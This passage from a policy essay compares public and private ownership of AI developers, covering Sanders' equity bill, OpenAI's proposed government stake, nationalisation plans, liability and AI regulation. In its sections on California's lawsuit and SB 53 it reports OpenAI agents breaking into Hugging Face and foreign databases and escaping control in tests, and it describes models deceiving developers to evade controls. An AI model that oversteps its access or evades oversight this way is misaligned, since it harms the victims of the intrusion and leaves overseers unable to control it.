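| Yearly income at 5 percent | $31 billion | $350 billion |
| Yearly income per person | $91 | $1,023 |
| Income lost in a three-month delay | $7.8 billion | $87.5 billion |
| Loss per person | $23 | $256 |

A delay at one company would cost each American about as much as a cheap meal for two, but an industry-wide pause would cost a family of four about $1,000. Politicians who had promised that money would find the pause hard to defend. American states that run lotteries have a similar reason to keep people playing.

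The government already loses some tax when a company earns less. If OpenAI paid the federal rate of 21 percent on its profits and gave the rest to its shareholders, three months without profit would cost the treasury about $4.2 billion in tax. If the government also held a 50 percent stake, it would lose about $12 billion in total. The bill would therefore nearly triple the government's financial interest in avoiding the delay.

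The fund would often lose less from a delay at one company than a shareholder who owned only that company would. If OpenAI were delayed, some of its customers would switch to Anthropic or Google while they waited, and the fund would own half of those companies' AI businesses too. The commission might therefore be more patient about safety than a shareholder who owned only OpenAI. This is similar to Bostrom's reason for spreading shares in AI companies around the world. However, the companies' managers and employees would still want to beat their competitors.

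The commission might not be able to use this advantage, because the bill would forbid it to vote its shares in any way that coordinated the conduct of competing companies. That ban seems to rule out the joint slowdown that several companies' leaders favoured in September, which is perhaps the most useful thing a common owner could arrange. But American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since the government's directors at every company would have the same goals. If the group is right, the commission could slow all the companies down by telling its directors to take public safety seriously, but it could weaken competition on price and quality in the same way.

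The income estimate in the table is also very optimistic. Sanders told reporters that it would come from company dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. The companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American businesses, together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

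If dividends fell short, Congress could accept smaller payments or press the companies to earn more. Pressing them would bring back the pressure for revenue that public ownership was supposed to remove. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026), Kimball also objects that the government would have an incentive to keep these companies from failing. The bill would ban using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could rescue a company with other money.

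Roll Call expected the bill to fail while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI's own idea is much more modest. In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was in preliminary talks about giving the government 5 percent of its shares. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the other leading American developers would also contribute 5 percent, though it was unclear whether they wanted to. A public fund would hold the shares and might pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent and reports that the company had discussed the idea with White House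 officials for over a year.

At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that annually, every American would receive about $9 a year. Existing owners would bear the cost of the donation. One of the largest is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that already exists to benefit the public, which owns a little over a fifth of the company and would give up roughly $13 billion.

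Nobody has reported that the government would get directors or a veto over releases. Without them, the same people would make the decisions about ChatGPT, so the donation would not directly weaken any of the four routes to harm. It might slightly increase commercial harm by giving officials a reason to be lenient with OpenAI. This is a reasonable worry given the timing of the talks. The White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, so the company was offering shares to a government that was also deciding when it could sell its product.

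Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a broader version of this objection. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes his warning that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. Supporters could reply that a 5 percent stake is small. In OpenAI, it would bring in about $3 billion a year at the same payout, which should not be enough to sway a government that spends trillions. The temptation to protect that income would grow if the government sent the money out as cheques with a president's name on them.

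Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement by early December. The deal would probably need an act of Congress, and DeHaven points out that the federal government still has no sovereign wealth fund to receive the shares. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan one, but a president cannot create one alone.

### The president's portfolio

Trump has been acquiring shares in companies without using such a fund. The federal government had stakes in 41 companies by December 1, 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. They range from small mining firms to Intel. In June, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" of them to the public. More recently, he has talked about taking a stake in Nvidia, which supplies chips to most leading American AI developers.

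The Nvidia plan is still vague. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reports that Trump had not taken the idea to the company and that nobody had disclosed a size, price or timetable. Charles's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned against the plan.

The Intel deal shows how such a stake can come about. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes papers from a shareholder lawsuit over the 9.9 percent stake in Intel that the government took in 2025. According to material prepared for Intel's board, a government lawyer told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also received advice that "rejection will have consequences". This account comes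 from one side's notes, and the full minutes of the board's meetings remain sealed.

This is strong evidence for the objection about political interference, but less clearly evidence against state shareholding. The government pressured Intel before it owned any shares, and could do so because it controlled grants that Intel was expecting. It would have had that power even if Congress had banned state shareholdings. The stake was mostly passive, with no seat on the board, but it gave Trump a reason to care about Intel's share price, and Primack notes that he regularly boasts about its rise.

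A US government stake in Nvidia could affect the race with China. The government decides which chips Nvidia may sell there, and as a shareholder it would gain from larger sales. It already had some financial interest in these exports, because in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Owning shares would give the government another financial reason to allow chip sales to China, even if it believed Chinese AI was a serious danger.

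The state can also take control while spending hardly any money. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. The effect of a golden share in an AI developer would depend far more on its terms than on the number of shares the government held. It could let the president stop a dangerous release, but if it also covered the rules on who could use the model and for what, a president could use it to remove restrictions like Anthropic's.

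### National laboratories for failed companies

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Chinese and open-source developers also give away models that are only a little worse. Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors give up on them.

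It would then split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like the national laboratories, the government research centres that grew out of the Manhattan Project. Congress would fund and oversee it. The part that runs the computers would become a locally or regionally owned utility, like a public water or electricity company. Regulators would limit its prices while leaving it enough money to invest.

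Of the 2026 proposals, this one would probably do the most to reduce commercial harm. The public laboratories would take no money from advertisers and would train their models only on licensed data. They would also weigh the cost of each new model against its benefit to the public. Schneier and Sanders think companies, by contrast, train ever larger models partly to impress investors. A manager at a public laboratory would have little reason to demand 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, as long as Congress did not judge the laboratory by its popularity.

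The effect on misuse by users would depend on what kind of openness the laboratories adopted. Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to become "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. The laboratories would lose the power to ban criminals if they published the models' weights, but could keep it if they published only test results and details of the training data.

Separating the computers from the laboratory might also protect somewhat against misuse by the owner. An official who wanted to search people's conversations would need the cooperation of the local utilities storing them, some of which would answer to mayors or governors from another party. But the model's files would be stored in many more places, so thieves would have more chances to steal them.

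The national laboratories are a less reassuring model than their name suggests, because three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, develop and maintain American nuclear weapons. Putting OpenAI in the same system would place a developer of general-purpose AI alongside military work, under a department the president controls. Schneier and Sanders rely on "democratic oversight" to prevent misconduct at the laboratories but do not explain how a laboratory could refuse an improper order.

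One fear is that a state-owned chatbot would give the government a hold over information. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and an official could change the answers without anyone noticing. American courts let the government express its own views in its publications, and a judge might treat a government chatbot's answers the same way. Trump has already tried to influence language models' answers by ordering federal agencies, in July 2025, to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

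Defenders of public ownership can reply that private owners have the same power, as Musk does with Grok, and that several democracies have public broadcasters that criticise their governments. A secure budget is an important part of that independence. The US Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion from public broadcasting in July 2025, after Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. A public AI laboratory that relied on Congress for annual funding could face the same threat. Funding it several years in advance would reduce that threat, and people would be better protected if they could still choose a private chatbot.

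### Could the government hire the people?

Critics also doubt that a public laboratory could keep enough skilled staff. Schneier and Sanders want to match pay to the civil service's, and they accept that some researchers would leave. Senator Sanders's commission would have a similar problem. His bill would cap its staff's pay at less than $200,000 a year. No one who had worked for an AI company in the previous two years could serve on the commission, and members could not join one for five years after leaving. These rules would make corruption less likely, but they would also exclude most people who have recently trained a frontier model.

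The objection is weaker in the situation Schneier and Sanders describe. Researchers now earn enormous sums because investors expect enormous profits. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both collapsed, their shares would be worth little and other companies would probably be offering less too. The objection would be much stronger if only one of them failed while Google and Meta prospered, because those two would start recruiting its researchers before Congress had passed a law.

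The government could also pay staff more than Schneier and Sanders suggest. Private companies, universities and non-profits run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under contract. Staff at those 16 laboratories are not civil servants, so the laboratories can pay them more than the government's pay scale allows, though still far less than a leading AI company offers.

These laboratories have expertise in running large computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, ranked first on the main list of supercomputers in 2024 and has about 44,000 AI-capable chips. By mid-2025, Musk's AI company had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site. A public laboratory would have to learn to work at a larger scale, though it could do so with engineers it took over from the failed company.

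The cost would be harder to deal with. Schneier and Sanders put the federal government's research budget at $200 billion, and Anthropic's commitments for a single year would take more than a third of it. Bankruptcy would reduce the cost, because a court can release a failed company from many of its contracts. A public laboratory could also train fewer models, since it wouldn't need to attract investors. But if it spent much less than its rivals, it would soon stop being a frontier laboratory.

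The plan also depends on the companies running out of money, which looks further away than it did in the summer. Anthropic sold its shares successfully in November, and investors value OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars. Schneier and Sanders do not say when they expect the money to run out. Until it does, the plan would not change the race between the companies.

### Public laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore

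Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. All three make language models that anyone can download. Two public universities in Switzerland developed Apertus. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trains Spain's ALIA models to work well in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Singapore's SEA-LION models focus on South-East Asian languages, which American companies have often neglected.

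The table compares them with DeepSeek, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models.

| Developer | Model size | Money or computing |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Apertus (2025) | 70 billion parameters | About 6 million chip-hours, worth perhaps $12–18 million at rental prices |
| Spain: ALIA (2025) | 40 billion | Shares a supercomputer that cost about €151 million |
| Singapore: SEA-LION (2023–25) | Up to 70 billion, mostly adapted from companies' models | A programme of S$70 million, or about US$52 million |
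| DeepSeek: V3 (2024) | 671 billion | About 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run |

Anthropic's computing bills and other commitments for one year are more than 1,000 times the budget of Singapore's programme, so the public laboratories are unlikely to compete at the frontier.

The comparison with DeepSeek is more surprising, because Apertus took about twice as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek's model but was much weaker. This is partly because DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments. The Swiss team also followed stricter rules about data, and removed material from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it. But DeepSeek also had better methods, including a design that uses only a small part of the model for each word. This gives some support to the objection about expertise, because a government can buy chips more easily than it can build a team that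 can use them well.

Singapore shows another limit on what public ownership can achieve with a small budget. Its laboratory trained its first models from scratch but then began adapting open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This is a sensible way to spend $52 million, but it means that a company, in Alibaba's case a Chinese one, has already made most of the decisions about what the model learned.

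These laboratories have done little to weaken any of the four routes so far. They have no advertisers or investors to please, but most people who might be harmed by a flattering chatbot are using a commercial one. Their models are too weak to make the leading companies hurry or slow down. They also provide little evidence of how a government would behave with a frontier model, since a police force that wanted to search millions of messages could download a better model from Alibaba. Their main value for safety may be their staff, because a government that wants to inspect a private developer needs people who have trained a large model, and few of them work outside the companies.

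## Could law change a private owner's incentives instead?

Law could give private owners many of the incentives to be careful that reformers hope non-profit or state ownership would provide, but current law does so only weakly. A developer that had to pay for the harm it caused would have more reason not to skip a safety test, whoever owned it. But some harms are too large for any company to pay for or too hard to trace, and the fines in California's AI law are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies it covers. Rules also can't cover every decision, so some would still be left to the owner.

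### Making the company pay

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will use a company's model to do $1 billion of damage to hospitals. The company could cut that chance to 2 percent by spending $40 million on better safeguards. The expected damage would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so the safeguards are worth twice what they cost. But the company would be paying for safeguards that benefit the hospitals.

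The table shows how the company's decision depends on what it would have to pay, ignoring any damage to its reputation.

| What the company must pay | Expected payment without safeguards | Expected payment with safeguards | Saving | Does it spend the $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| All the damage | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |
| All the damage, but it owns only $300 million | $30 million | $6 million | $24 million | No |
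| All the damage, but victims can prove only one case in four | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million | No |

If a company is liable for all the harm done with its AI, it buys the safeguards because it wants to make money. Nobody has to replace its managers or weaken their interest in profit.

The third row shows what happens when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Its shareholders do not normally have to pay the rest, so the company ignores any damage beyond what it can lose. Even the largest developers could not pay for the worst harms. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, nearly 13 times OpenAI's latest valuation. If OpenAI's model helped somebody cause a pandemic like that, the company's shares would also be worth far less by the time the victims collected damages. A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, but no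 insurer would cover trillions of dollars.

The harm is difficult to trace. A hospital may never learn which model wrote the code that locked its computers, since the criminals may have used several models, or an open-weight model on their own machines. A court could make up for untraced cases by quadrupling the damages in the traced ones. But the company in the example would then owe $4 billion, which it would be less likely to have.

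Liability works worst when the owner is a government. The US government lets people sue over some kinds of negligence by its employees, but not over officials' policy judgements. People who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada lost a lawsuit for this reason in 1987, and received compensation only after Congress passed a special law in 1990. Officials could use the same defence for how they chose to test a state-owned model.

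American states have their own immunity. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court. Even if a government agreed to pay, the money would come from taxpayers, and the officials responsible might lose nothing.

### California's case against OpenAI

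On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The case is the most important current test of AI liability. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, and that the agents also attacked foreign government databases holding health information.

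In the complaint, Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to what critics of profit-seeking owners believe. But he is suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. If he is right about the culture, it developed even though a charity appoints the company's directors.

He makes two main legal claims. He argues that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its practices are a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a very old kind of claim that governments have used against activities that endanger a community, such as a factory polluting a river. It is important here because California fears much greater damage than has happened so far. Compensation comes after the harm, but a judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to change a dangerous activity before it does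 worse.

The fines alone might not worry OpenAI. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could also count each person whom OpenAI misled, and a million people would bring the fine to $2.5 billion for one defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI did not intend to sell the model most responsible. A court order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the money.

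OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also points to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI is right that other companies' models have broken into real systems, but that could equally be a reason to hold all the companies liable. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

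Other states are suing over harm to people who used ChatGPT. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit includes a claim of strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care, so the court does not have to judge how well the company tested the product. Florida is also suing Altman personally. A judgment against him would cost the person who makes the decisions, whereas a fine on OpenAI would mostly cost its shareholders.

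### Present duties and penalties

Lawsuits rely mostly on general laws that are much older than AI. California and the European Union also have rules written specifically for AI developers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; report regularly on the risks of using models internally | Document the models; for the most capable ones, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
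| Enforcer | The state attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Power to evaluate a model | Not under this law | Yes |
| Power to take a model off the market | Not under this law | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California fine, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at $1 million, equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Under the European limit given in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the largest fine for a company with four quarters like that would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times as much. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the power to order a model off the European market, which could cost a developer even more. That power is the nearest AI equivalent to the nuclear regulator's power to shut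 a reactor, which seems to have made private owners careful.

A large fine has little effect if nobody detects the violation. The EU's enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, when its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In California, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

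Private owners can also lobby for weaker rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the bill. SB 53 followed in 2025, but it lost liability provisions in the legislature, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

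The incidents of 2026 have changed the politics of AI regulation in California. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's change of position. In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, sets out the state's next steps towards mandatory standards.

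### Blocking Fable 5

The US government has already stopped a company from offering a model, though it owned no part of the company and had no AI licensing law. In mid-June 2026, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on that model and Mythos 5. Export controls let the government restrict what foreigners can receive, and it has used them for decades to keep military technology from rival countries.

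Officials treated the suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards as a threat to national security, but published no evidence or details. Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. According to the Cairo Review, officials may also have had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos, but this is unlikely to have been their main reason.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier to block attempts to exploit the weakness (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). This could mean that the government was right about the danger, or only that Anthropic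 would do whatever brought its customers back soonest. Either way, about two weeks without access led to a new safeguard. The Cairo Review takes the episode as a sign that the main dispute has shifted from ownership of AI to authority over it.

The episode is a poor example of how to give companies an incentive, though. A threat to block a model makes a developer more careful only if the developer knows what would lead to a block, and Anthropic had no published standard for how secure Fable 5 had to be. The Cairo Review also warns that unpredictable interventions make open-weight models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because Washington has less control over them.

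### The gaps in the rules

SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, although legislators had written it with dangerous AI incidents in mind. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but probably not all. A state emergency official later told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

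Because the law did not settle the matter, OpenAI itself decided to disclose the break-in and chose which outsiders could investigate it. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks before that period began. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

In terms of Hart and colleagues' theory, a regulation is an incomplete contract, and the stronger it is, the less the owner's residual control matters. Their model can show how much less if it includes p, the share of the damage that the law makes a private owner pay for. The owner then cuts costs until c′ − p × b′ = 1, instead of ignoring b′. The table uses the earlier worked example, with damage of 1 for each unit of cost-cutting.

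| Share of the damage a private owner pays for | Effort on cutting costs | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| 25 percent | 2.56 | 4.28 |
| 50 percent | 1.78 | 4.78 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 5 |

An honest state owner also produced a surplus of 4.78. In this example, the law has to make a private owner pay for half of the damage before private ownership is as good as honest state ownership. If each unit of cost-cutting did twice as much damage, the private owner would have to pay for 70 percent of it. Changing the owner therefore helps most where cutting corners is very dangerous and the law makes a private owner pay for little of the damage.

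Rules do little when they depend on things nobody can specify or check, such as how hard a company looked for flaws. Rules that rely on testing can also miss dangers that appear after the test. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a model can become more capable without new training. Users can give it more computing time for each problem, connect it to better tools, or combine it with data the developer never had. For example, a government could add classified information about weapons or software flaws, and a test before release would not reveal what the model could then do.

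But changing who owns an AI company would not guarantee that its leaders know what its agents are doing. OpenAI's leaders had the right to stop their agents in early July, but did not know how much the agents were communicating. A minister in charge of a state laboratory would have needed the same information, which an outside inspector could also collect.

Arnold and Llerena would deal with the gaps by letting an agency update the rules and investigate incidents. This would make private ownership safer, but it would also transfer some residual control to the state. That control would help officials who wanted to misuse AI themselves, though the company could still sue.

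### Dean Ball's private regulators

Some critics of government regulation want to give part of this control to private bodies instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing organisations to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that met a higher standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over harm that users do with its models. Ball's main aim is to prevent the gravest harms, such as cyberattacks, fraud and physical injury.

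He doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough to AI. Competing certifiers could try different methods, and the government would oversee them. Because individual models change too often to be a good basis for rules, the certifiers would examine the whole company, including models it used only internally. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

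A company's incentive to join Ball's plan depends on how strong liability already is. In the hospital example, a company with full liability expects to pay $60 million: $40 million for safeguards and $20 million for the remaining damage. If a certifier required the same safeguards, joining would cost only $40 million, ignoring the certifier's fee. The company would gain $20 million, and the victims would lose that much in compensation. But if victims could prove only one case in four, the company would expect to pay just $25 million with no safeguards, so it would not join. The plan would therefore work best where courts already make developers pay for misuse, because few developers would join where liability is weak.

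Certifiers that compete for developers' business might also compete to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball anticipates this and includes measures against it. Those measures would have to work well, because a certified developer with weak safeguards could no longer expect to be punished through lawsuits over misuse. The certificate would protect a developer only when someone outside the company misused its AI. Nobody outside OpenAI used its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the break-in.

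California has adopted part of the idea. Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California's standards would differ from everyone else's, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor. The state has until January 2029 to set up its register of auditors, which is slow for a system whose main expected advantage was speed.
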